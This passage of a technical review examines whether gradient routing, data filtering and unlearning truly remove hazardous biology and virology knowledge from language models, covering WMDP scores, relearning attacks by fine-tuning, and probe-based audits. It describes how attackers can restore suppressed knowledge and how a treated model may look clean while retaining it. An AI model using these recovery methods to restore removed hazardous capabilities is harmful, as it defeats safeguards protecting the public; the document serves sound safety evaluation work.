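The result for the neighbouring subjects is easier to defend. SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did, but its loss on biology was higher. Because it trained on the medicine and chemistry articles, it had more chances to pick up biology. The ablated module may have absorbed the biology in those articles, or the remaining parameters may hold it but have lost some ability to use it after ablation. Either would raise the loss above a filtered model's. So once an ablated model is as bad at biology as a filtered one, an even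 higher loss is not further evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues also convert loss into compute, but use the learning curve of a single baseline model trained on all the data. During training, they measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times and fit a curve to the results:

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are fitted separately for each domain. Turning the curve round gives the step at which the baseline reached any loss ℓ:

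s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of a tested model is then

compute ratio = s(tested model's loss) / s(baseline's final loss)

A model as good as the finished baseline scores 1, and a better one scores above 1.

In an invented example, a baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss curve has A = 6, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, which gives a final loss of 2.39. If an ablated model has a loss of 2.50, the baseline reached that loss at step (6/2.5)¹⁰, or about 6,340, so the compute ratio is 0.63. If the ablated model's loss were 2.70, the step would be about 2,940 and the ratio 0.29.

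Late in training, lowering the loss a little takes many steps, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. In the first case, the ablated model's predictions are nearly as good as the finished baseline's, despite the ratio of 0.63. It gives the right token a typical probability of 8.2%, compared with 9.2% for the baseline.

### Children's stories with topics removed

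In the smaller of their two main experiments, Roland and colleagues used SimpleStories, a set of two million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Four topics each had a GRAM module, and the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one of the four module topics each.

GRAM and the matching filtered model both scored 0.99 on "Alien Encounters" when they kept that topic. On "A Deadline or Time Limit", which both were supposed to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. By this measure, switching off the deadline module was at least as effective as leaving the deadline stories out of training.

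Both models still predict deadline stories fairly well, about as well as the baseline did three fifths of the way through training. The baseline had read roughly three fifths of the deadline stories by then, but the filtered model never read any, so it must have learned what it needed from the other topics. Those share the same simple English, the same sorts of characters and probably a few deadlines. A ratio of 0.65 therefore can't mean that 65% of the knowledge remains, and GRAM may still know something about deadlines even though it matches the filtered model.

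The models' stories show more clearly what was missing. One prompt began with a boy named Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The model trained without alien stories wrote about a little robot jumping out of a broomstick. These two continuations had no aliens, but they were as fluent as the first and still told a story about a mysterious visitor. Each continuation is a single random sample, so they illustrate the scores but add little evidence.

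The compute ratios below are averaged over all configurations. The adapters are the low-rank kind described earlier, trained on a frozen base. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes a finished model towards evenly spread guesses on the target text.

| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
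| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

DEMix has by far the lowest score on removed topics, but only because it scores poorly on everything. The adapters also seem to remove more than filtering does, but their base model is weaker on general stories because it trained for only part of the budget. Dividing each method's score on removed topics by its score on general stories roughly corrects for these differences. The ratio is 0.82 for GRAM, 0.81 for filtering and 0.82 for adapters, so the three removed about the same amount relative to their general ability. The ratio for DEMix is 1.04, which gives no sign of specific removal.

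MaxEnt's 0.84 is closer to the others than it deserves, since fine-tuning brought back nearly all of what it had taken away.

Roland and colleagues also raised the number of special topics from 4 to 20 while holding their combined share of the training text at 20%. GRAM's scores on removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, well below its scores of about 0.9 on topics it kept. Scores on removed topics rose slightly as they added topics, which they attribute to each topic having less text.

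### Four specialist domains

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Roland and colleagues replaced the stories with real text from GRAM's four specialist domains. A model that had never read a scientific paper would do badly on virology papers simply because it was unfamiliar with their style, including citations and section headings. To rule this out, they included 160 million tokens of general scientific papers in the core data and processed them in the same way as the specialist ones.

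GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models on general text, the domains it kept and the domains it removed. It took one training run, while filtering took five. The results are averages over five configurations, and those for removed domains also combine several subjects. An average could hide a domain where removal worked poorly, so a developer worried about virology would need the virology figure separately.

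Adapters did as well as GRAM here, and at every model size Roland and colleagues tried. With the relevant module or adapter switched on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology and the adapters about 0.95. In a separate test on models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules out of low-rank adapters and trained ordinary added neurons on a frozen base. The form of the module made little difference, but it mattered whether the module learned alongside the rest of the network or afterwards.

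GRAM did better than the adapters in two situations. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four parts at once, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, while the adapters got worse in every domain. GRAM also removed much more than the adapters did in the earlier test with half the labels missing. That test used 400-million-parameter models, and to get good results Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from about 10% of the baseline's MLP width to 1.25%. Based on these results, a developer who has reliable labels and needs only one module at a time has little reason to prefer GRAM.

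### Why larger models look better at forgetting

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general text in step, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and kept the specialist text at 1% of that amount. To save compute, they tested only the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three domains. (Their blog post describes virology as the removed domain, but in the paper's experiment it is the one they kept.)

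On the removed domains, the compute ratio fell as the models grew, and filtering, GRAM and adapters all followed this trend closely. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics mostly by getting better at predicting ordinary English, which a filtered model learns from other text. A large model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement comes from learning physics itself, and a filtered model can't match that improvement.

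The measure is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues caution in the blog post that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. Suppose a small baseline has a loss of 3.3 on nuclear physics and its ablated counterpart has 3.4, while a large baseline has 2.4 and its ablated counterpart has 2.7. The gap has tripled, yet the large ablated model predicts physics papers much better than the small model that trained on them. A developer who considers a certain level of physics knowledge dangerous would need to know whether the ablated model is below that level, which a falling compute ratio doesn't show.

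The trend is also less certain for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues did only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology, the domain it kept, rose above the trend. They traced this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches. In a test at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but barely affected the score on removed domains, so the change probably doesn't explain the improvement in removal.

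### Questions with right answers

How well a model predicts papers is an indirect measure of what it knows about their subject. A model can lower its loss by learning how virologists write, and knowing an important fact may hardly change its average loss. Multiple-choice questions test for facts more directly. Shilov and colleagues say SGTM's models were too small to give meaningful results on such tests, and GRAM's main results are all reported as losses. The best evidence on what multiple-choice tests measure comes from data filtering.

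WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, has 1,273 questions. Subject experts wrote them to cover knowledge related to biological threats but not harmful in itself. The topics include virology, the history of bioweapons, genetic techniques for viruses, and the viral vectors used in gene therapy. The test covers facts, but making a weapon would also take other abilities.

The standard error measures how far luck is likely to move a guessing model's score from 25%:

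standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 0.0121, or 1.2 percentage points

After Jin and colleagues treated it with REX, the Qwen3.5 model scored 32.4% on the biosecurity questions, which is 7.4 points above chance, or about six standard errors. It got about 412 questions right, where guessing would give 318. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, even if some questions overlap and the true standard error is a little larger. But a model can beat chance on this test without knowing any virology.

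### Answering without the question

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They then gave three open models the four answers without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they seem to have relied on many of the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust ones.

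They also trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last stage it let a classifier rescue documents that the list had caught. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' performance on unrelated subjects. These are the scores on WMDP-Bio in per cent:

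| | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models are the closest thing available to a model that never learned the material, and they score about 40%. An auditor who expected 25% from a clean model would wrongly conclude that they had kept a lot of dangerous knowledge. Even on the 868 robust questions, where the standard error is about 1.5 points, the filtered models score at least six standard errors above chance. They may be using subtler clues, general biology, or documents that the filter missed, but the score alone can't show which.

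Discarding the shortcut questions also removes some of the questions on which knowledge matters most. Filtering lowered the score on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, but by only 9 on the robust ones. If a model could answer the shortcut questions from clues alone, removing biology text should have made little difference to its score on them. Some questions seem to count as shortcuts because a model that knows virology can recognise the only true statement among the four answers.

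The strongly filtered model scored 39.9%, higher than REX's 32.4%, even though it was much smaller than Qwen3.5 and trained on far less text. If Qwen3.5 had lost only its knowledge of biosecurity, it should still be good at eliminating implausible answers and should score at least as high as the filtered model. REX's score is closer to chance, which suggests that the cleanup also disrupted the model's ability to handle such questions. This fits the earlier evidence that the cleanup mostly suppressed knowledge. However, this comparison is across different models, and only a filtered version of Qwen3.5 could show what score to expect from Qwen3.5 without this knowledge.

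### Removing the choices

In a stricter version of the test, called cloze, the auditor gives the model the question without the list of answers, so the model can't compare them. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues found 1,076 questions that work in this form and left out the rest, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. The filtered models scored at about chance, and the unfiltered one scored 36.3%.

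That is much better evidence of absence than 40% on the original test, but the cloze test is also less sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 72.4% on the ordinary questions and 46.3% on the cloze ones. A model may contain enough information to recognise the right answer and still assign a higher probability to a differently worded one. So a score at chance is good evidence of absence only if the full model did clearly better on the same questions.

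Filtered models could also do badly because a filter aimed at biology removes biology exams, so the models see fewer multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that matched their list of terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained.

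They had no such check on the choice of topics. They drew their list of terms from a collection of papers that includes the ones used to write the WMDP questions, so the filter was well suited to removing what the test covers. A document about some other route to a biological threat could have passed the filter, and no question would have revealed it. The same problem arises when a module's labels come from the material used to test it.

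A model that matches its filtered counterpart on all these tests can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included each question's abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM.

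## Testing whether removed knowledge comes back with fine-tuning

The relearning test checks whether ablation removed a model's knowledge or only suppressed it. An auditor fine-tunes the ablated model on text about the target subject, such as virology, and records how fast its performance improves. The auditor then gives the same fine-tuning to a filtered model, which was trained on data that left virology out. If ablation only suppressed the knowledge, the ablated model should improve faster, because fine-tuning only has to undo the suppression, while the filtered model has to learn virology from the new text.

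The speed of relearning means little without the filtered model for comparison, because any language model that has learned English and some general biology will pick up some virology from a few hundred papers.

Removed knowledge can also return when the fine-tuning data contains no text on the target subject, as it did after REX's cleanup. But suppression that survives ordinary fine-tuning may still fail after training on the subject itself, so an auditor needs to test both kinds of training.

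### Fixing the goal or fixing the text

In one of the two common ways to run the test, the auditor sets a goal, usually the loss of a model trained on all the data, and measures how much target text each model needs to reach it. This shows how much text an attacker would need, but the auditor must have plenty of target text and enough computing power to train each model until it reaches the goal.

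The auditor can instead fix the amount of text and record the best performance each model reaches during training, which takes less compute. The auditor uses the best result rather than the final one because a model that trains repeatedly on a small sample eventually memorises it and gets worse at other text on the same subject.

Both versions measure performance on target text that the fine-tuning data doesn't include.

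### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text until each model's biology loss fell to that of the model trained on unfiltered data. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, to the unfiltered model.

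| Starting model | Steps to reach the unfiltered model's loss | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The SGTM model needed about two thirds that much biology text, which is close to learning the subject again. The model treated with RMU needed about a tenth.

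The gap between RMU and the other models is large, but RMU was applied fairly lightly. It adjusted the MLPs in three layers over 250 updates, with a batch size of four, so fine-tuning had little to undo. The order of the other three models is less certain. All the step counts are multiples of 25, which suggests that Shilov and colleagues measured the loss every 25 steps. If so, the weak filter was only one measurement ahead of SGTM.

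SGTM's biology loss also stayed above the strict filter's for the first 150 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because SGTM's loss started higher.

### Whether damage explains the slow recovery

A damaged model may relearn slowly because it has become worse at learning anything. This is a concern for SGTM, whose ablated model was worse at general text than either filtered model.

Shilov and colleagues checked this by repeating the fine-tuning on versions of the filtered models saved earlier in training, when their loss on general topics was about the same as SGTM's. They used the weak filter's model from step 8,500 and the strict filter's from step 8,000, out of 9,689 steps. Both were slightly worse at general text than SGTM, so the comparison did not favour the filtered models.

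The SGTM model reached the goal in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, but then the two curves merged. The SGTM model's biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's for roughly the first 100 steps.

Shilov and colleagues take the fast early fall as a sign that ablation had removed some biology only superficially. But most of the recovery was slow, and once the curves had merged, SGTM was learning no faster than the weakly filtered model, which had never trained on the biology articles. Both models had trained on articles about medicine and chemistry, so both may have known some biology from those.

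The control also matches the models only on general loss. A model that stopped training early and a model with parts missing may differ in how well they learn, even if they predict general text equally well.

### GRAM's fixed sample of text

For each domain removed from their 800-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues took a fixed sample of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The sample was about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the 40 million in the domain's training data. They trained each model on this sample for up to 200 passes, at a quarter of the highest learning rate used in pretraining, and recorded the lowest loss on separate text. They then converted that loss into a compute ratio.

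GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did. Fine-tuning undid most of the effect of the unlearning method MaxEnt.

The experiment on children's stories shows the pattern in more detail. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. The table gives the compute ratios on removed topics, and the last column divides the second score by the first.

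| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| Adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.18 |

The filtered models never saw stories on the removed topics during pretraining, so their gain shows how much a model can learn from the sample alone. GRAM and the adapters gained by the same factor as the filtered models. If either had retained substantial knowledge of these topics, it should have gained more.

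MaxEnt gained more and ended at 0.98, almost level with the baseline's 1, though MaxEnt's error ranges were several times wider than filtering's. The baseline did not get the extra fine-tuning and would probably have scored above 1 with it, so MaxEnt's recovery may be less complete than its score suggests. DEMix had the largest relative gain, but this is more likely to reflect a badly trained model improving quickly than hidden knowledge.

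Recovery can also be modest in a model that has kept a great deal. Roland and colleagues varied p_as, the chance that target text trains the core as well as the module:

| | Removed topics, before fine-tuning | Removed topics, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Target text never trains the core (p_as = 0) | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Target text always trains the core (p_as = 1) | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At the higher setting, the core learned the removed topics directly, yet fine-tuning raised its score slightly less than at the lower setting. Its score was already high before fine-tuning, so the knowledge wasn't hidden. An auditor who looked only at the gain would have rated the two models about equal. The score before fine-tuning shows what knowledge the ablated model can still use, and the gain gives some indication of what it holds but can't use.

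### Small tests of Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on their small models trained on children's stories. They retrained each model on 64 forest stories, recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forest stories, and compared that loss with the loss before any unlearning.

With every forest story labelled, RMU produced the highest loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of its effect. Filtering was the most robust to retraining. Expand, Route, Ablate ended with a higher loss than RMU, but it had also made the model worse in general. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for this, the two methods were about equally robust. Combining them worked better than using either alone.

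This result is much weaker than SGTM's. With perfect labels, ablation didn't match filtering and was no more robust than a method that mainly suppresses knowledge. But Expand, Route, Ablate kept a higher loss after retraining than filtering did when some forest stories had no label, because the filtered model then learned from those stories too.

The test on the 0.7-billion-parameter virology model used even less text. Deleting the module had raised the loss by 1.69 on virology and by 1.94 on general web text, so it had damaged the model's general ability at least as much as its knowledge of virology. Cloud and colleagues repaired this damage by training the model on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two virology documents. This left the small rise in virology loss described earlier.

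The order of those steps matters. If an auditor starts a relearning test before repairing the model, the loss on virology will fall steeply as the model relearns how to predict ordinary English, and the curve will look like suppressed knowledge coming back. Cloud and colleagues avoided this problem, but they reported no filtered model of the same size, so their result can't show how much virology a model that had never learned it would have picked up from the same two documents.

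### Testing on facts the fine-tuning doesn't teach

All of these tests fine-tune a model on a subject and then test it on the same subject. Some of the improvement may be recovered knowledge and some may be new learning, and comparing the model with a filtered one separates the two only indirectly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) separated them by choosing the facts more carefully.

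They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A method has removed that fact if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. In symbols, with θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after removal and Y for the answer,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. A filtered model satisfies it for any such fact that appears only in the text left out of training.

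Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help with the rest. They apply the unlearning method to all the facts, then split them at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since T contains no clues to V, any accuracy on V above chance must come from knowledge that was already in the model's weights.

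The attack can work because the unlearning method treated T and V the same way. If the method only made the facts harder to access, training that makes T accessible again will often make V accessible too.

Deeb and Roger tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. One set of questions asked for the years of major 20th-century events. Another came from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, which they grouped into subjects with little in common. The third was a version of WMDP that left out questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, fine-tuned the model on four (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They tried several learning rates and reported results for the one that recovered the most knowledge, since a determined attacker would also choose the best one.

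They applied three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the target facts while keeping it low on other text. Each method had to preserve at least 95% of the model's accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep. They used ordinary prose for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the fine-tuning and testing.

They measured the outcome with a recovery rate:

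recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T

Fine-tuning the original model as well rules out practice with multiple-choice questions as an explanation for the result. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removing them.

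However, a model can get a recovery rate well above zero by guessing. If the original model gets 60% of four-choice questions right, a model that only guesses will get 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. With the same original model, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 52.8%, or about 79% of the original model's margin over chance. That is still most of the knowledge, but an auditor looking for small leaks should subtract chance first.

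Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove that information. Their results suggest that facts taught by fine-tuning may be easier to remove robustly than facts from pretraining. A developer who tests a removal method on invented facts added after pretraining could therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining.

### Using the design on a module

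Deeb and Roger tested unlearning methods, but an auditor could use the same design on a model with a removable module. The auditor would collect independent virology facts that the full model knows, split them into T and V, and fine-tune three models on T: the full model, the ablated model and a filtered model. Their accuracies on V would then give

retained share = (ablated − filtered) ÷ (full − filtered)

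If the full model scored 60%, the filtered model 40% and the ablated model 43%, the retained share would be (43 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 15%. The baseline is the filtered model's score rather than chance, as it was for WMDP. We can also use the filtered model to check whether the facts are independent. If fine-tuning on T makes it much better at V, then either some of the answers can be inferred from T or the model is getting better at taking the test.

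Small question sets would make such an estimate unreliable. With 157 questions, the standard error of a score near 40% is about 3.9 percentage points, more than the 3-point difference in the example. If the auditor used each of the five parts as V in turn, there would be 785 questions and a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect a large leak but might not be small enough to detect a minor one.

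A high score on V would be stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than a low score would be that it is gone, because knowledge in the retained parameters may depend on the module in a different way for each fact. In that case, fine-tuning on T wouldn't restore V even though the knowledge was still there. The auditor would also need models large enough to answer questions, which SGTM's were not. For smaller models, the auditor might instead measure the loss on the words that state each fact.

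If the labels miss whole subtopics, the auditor needs something other than a random split, which gives V the same mixture of subtopics as T. For example, if the developer's classifier tended to miss veterinary virology, the module may have absorbed the rest of the subject and left the veterinary facts in the retained parameters, so the auditor should report the score on those facts separately.

### Reading a curve between the two comparison models

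An ablated model may recover faster than the filtered model but still start with a much higher loss than the full model. The invented losses below show two such ablated models, A and B, as they train on virology.

| Virology tokens | Full model | Filtered model | Ablated model A | Ablated model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 5 million | 2.39 | 2.85 | 2.75 | 2.86 |
| 10 million | 2.39 | 2.75 | 2.68 | 2.75 |
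| 15 million | 2.38 | 2.68 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 20 million | 2.38 | 2.63 | 2.59 | 2.63 |

Before fine-tuning, both ablated models are worse at virology than the filtered model, so both would pass a test that only compares outputs. Both then improve faster than the filtered model over the first 5 million tokens. But once Model B catches up, it needs as much text as the filtered model to improve further, so its high starting loss probably came from superficial damage. In the control experiment, SGTM's curve had roughly the same shape as Model B's.

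Model A overtakes the filtered model. After 5 million tokens, it has the same loss as the filtered model after 10 million, and it stays about 5 million tokens ahead. It behaves as if its retained parameters already held what a filtered model would learn from 5 million tokens of virology. The horizontal distance between the loss curves is more informative than the vertical distance, which shrinks as both models approach the full model's loss even though A's lead in tokens stays the same.

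An auditor could check the size of the lead by training a few more comparison models with small, known amounts of virology in their data. Fine-tuning these in the same way would show which one model A most resembles. This would be expensive because each comparison model needs its own pretraining run, but a developer could do it at a smaller scale.

A lead doesn't prove that model A has kept facts about viruses, because detectors for the names of viral proteins left in its early layers would also help it relearn virology quickly. The T and V design can distinguish these cases because good detectors would help model A learn the facts in T but wouldn't supply the unrelated facts in V.

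Which result matters more depends on the attacker. An attacker who already has a large collection of virology papers benefits from any head start, whatever causes it. For one who has only part of the information and wants the model to supply the rest, the score on V is more relevant.

Slow relearning can have causes other than missing knowledge. Besides general damage, Deeb and Roger point to methods designed to make fine-tuning slower or harder. A model treated this way could keep all its old knowledge and still look like the filtered model, at least until an attacker found a better way to train it.

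### What the budget limits

Given enough text and computing power, anyone can teach virology to a model that never knew it. Every relearning result therefore applies only to the amount of training that the researchers tried, and the amounts differ enormously:

| | Model size | Target text | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia | 254 million | Up to 92 million tokens | Until the loss matched the unfiltered model's |
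| Roland and colleagues, specialist domains | 50 million to 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens per domain | Up to 200 passes |
| Roland and colleagues, children's stories | 26 million | 128 passages per topic | 75 steps |
| Cloud and colleagues, children's stories | 28 million | 64 stories | Best loss during retraining |
| Cloud and colleagues, virology | 0.7 billion | 2 documents | 20 steps |
| Deeb and Roger | 8 billion | 628 questions | Best of several learning rates |

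GRAM's test makes 200 passes through half a million tokens, for a total of about 100 million tokens of training, slightly more than SGTM's 92 million. But a model learns much less from reading the same 512 passages 200 times than from reading the same amount of new text. GRAM's test can therefore show that a small sample isn't enough to restore a domain, but not what an attacker with thousands of papers could do.

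Roland and colleagues describe their fine-tuning budget as that of a limited adversary. They expect even filtered models to recover partly with much more data or computing power, and cite O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* and Deeb and Roger in support. Shilov and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* for the more encouraging finding that filtered models withstand fine-tuning better than unlearned ones. These points are compatible because recovery takes more data or computing power after filtering but is still possible. In the Wikipedia experiment, a filtered model fully returned to the unfiltered model's loss.

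Fine-tuning every model on the same amount of text can also make larger models look more robust than they are. As Roland and colleagues increased the size of their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered less and less of the removed domains. They point out that this is to be expected, because the fine-tuning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew. That sample was about a fifth of each domain's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker trying to restore a larger model would presumably gather more text.

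Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, as Shilov and colleagues note about frontier models, so the 92 million tokens their small model needed are a poor guide to what an attacker would need for a model thousands of times larger. An auditor would have to repeat the test on a model of the size the developer plans to release, using several learning rates and a sample that grows in proportion to the training data.

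The test ends when the filtered model catches up with the full one. By then, a model that never had the knowledge can do as well as one that did, so more fine-tuning can't reveal anything further about what the ablated model had kept.

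## What interpretability tools can show about the remaining weights

A relearning test changes the model it examines, and after enough fine-tuning nobody can separate what the model had kept from what it has just learned. Interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, avoid this problem because they don't change its parameters. An auditor can use them to read information from the ablated model's activations, alter those activations and watch the output, or try to break the weights down into meaningful parts. If a tool recovers virology knowledge from the ablated model but not from a comparable filtered model, some of that knowledge probably remains in the retained parameters. If the tool recovers nothing, the auditor has to work out whether it would have found any virology knowledge that was there.

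### Decoders that try to rebuild the missing digits

Cloud and colleagues built such a test into their experiment on handwritten digits. The top half of their autoencoder's code was meant to hold only the digits 0–4, and the bottom half only 5–9. To check this, they trained two extra decoders, which they call certificates. Each certificate receives only the 16 numbers in its half of the code and is trained to rebuild all ten digits. The certificates' gradients don't reach the encoder, so training them doesn't change the code they are testing. If the main decoder can rebuild a 3 from the whole code and a certificate can't rebuild it from the bottom half, then the information about 3s should be in the top half.

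The table gives the error of the bottom-half certificate, averaged over 20 runs. The error is the average absolute difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. One penalty discourages large values in the code. The other, used only in the rows that use both, discourages correlation between the code's two halves.

| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
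| All digits without routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Gradient routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With routing and both penalties, the certificate produced nearly the same picture for every image of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. An error of 0.32 is therefore about what a decoder gets when it can't tell these images apart. This is strong evidence that the code holds little information that distinguishes them, because the certificate was a three-layer network trained on images of these same digits.

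A filtered model is a fair control only if the developer trained it in the same way as the ablated one. Two filtered encoders trained only on 5–9. The certificate rebuilt the unseen digits as well as the familiar ones when the encoder had no penalty, but mostly failed when it had one. Comparing the routed encoder's 0.32 with the unpenalised filtered encoder's 0.08 would therefore exaggerate how much more routing removes than filtering does. The difference is only 0.05 against the penalised filtered encoder, and even that comparison isn't exact because the routed encoder's penalty was three times as strong.

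In the last row, the certificate also failed on the digits that the bottom half was supposed to encode, so its failure on 0–4 is not evidence of a split. When Cloud and colleagues gave each group of digits its own main decoder, still without penalties, the certificate rebuilt both groups well, with errors of 0.09 and 0.08. A decoder's failure is informative only if a similar decoder succeeds on information that the code is known to contain.

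Cloud and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the digits 0–4 trained both halves of the code, much as virology text trains part of GRAM's core. With a stronger penalty on the bottom half, the certificate's error was 0.23 on 0–4 and 0.13 on 5–9, so the split was weaker but still present. They also divided an image classifier's 100 classes into two groups and found a clear split, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly.

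In both cases, the certificates tested activations at one point in the network. The encoder's earlier layers served both halves of the code, so deleting the top half would not remove the neurons in those layers that had learned to recognise the digits 0–4. The bottom-half certificate would not detect those neurons. An auditor would need to place decoders at many layers and positions in a transformer, because it passes information along the residual stream and between positions instead of forcing it all through one narrow code as an autoencoder does.

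### Reading the California dimension

The other internal test in the same paper used a language model with 303 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues reserved one dimension of its residual stream for learning to predict "California", and examined that dimension in two ways.

The first used the model's output vectors. At the end of its computation, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual stream by that token's output vector. For every token, Cloud and colleagues measured how closely this vector lined up with the reserved dimension:

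alignment = (the vector's entry for the reserved dimension) ÷ (the vector's length)

The most strongly aligned tokens, which had the most negative values, were "California" and the related words described earlier. A large negative number in the dimension therefore pushes the model towards those words.

They then added −30 to the dimension after layer 10 while the model generated text. In the samples they published, "California" appears in four of the five passages written with this change and in none of the five written without it, so the later layers clearly respond to the dimension. One of the four describes California's wine industry, and the altered passage that doesn't mention California is about the nervous system.

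Both results show that the dimension holds something about California, but not that the other dimensions hold nothing about it, which an auditor would need to know before deleting the dimension. The training rule applied only where "California" was the next token, so the model could still learn about the state in every dimension when it predicted the text that followed the word. To check whether the other dimensions hold such knowledge, an auditor would set this one to zero and see whether the model could still complete sentences about California.

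### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read some property from a network's activations. The network itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a trained weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and training changes only w and b. To find out if an ablated model still represents whether a virus has a DNA or RNA genome, an auditor could run the model on sentences that name a virus, record the activations at the name, train the probe on some of the viruses, and test it on others.

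*LUMOS* (2026) trains linear probes to tell right answers to questions from wrong ones. For each question, it makes one example with a right answer and another with a wrong one, usually a mistake the model produced. It records the activations at the last token in every layer and trains a separate probe on each layer. It then chooses the layer whose probe does best on a development set and reports that probe's average score for right answers in the test set.

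An auditor would also want the probe's scores for wrong answers, because a probe that leans towards calling everything right would get a high average on right answers. If the model under test writes the wrong answers, they will differ between the full, ablated and filtered models, and the probe might learn to recognise the model's own phrasing. Using the same answers for all three models would remove this difference and make it easier to detect whether the probe relies on phrasing.

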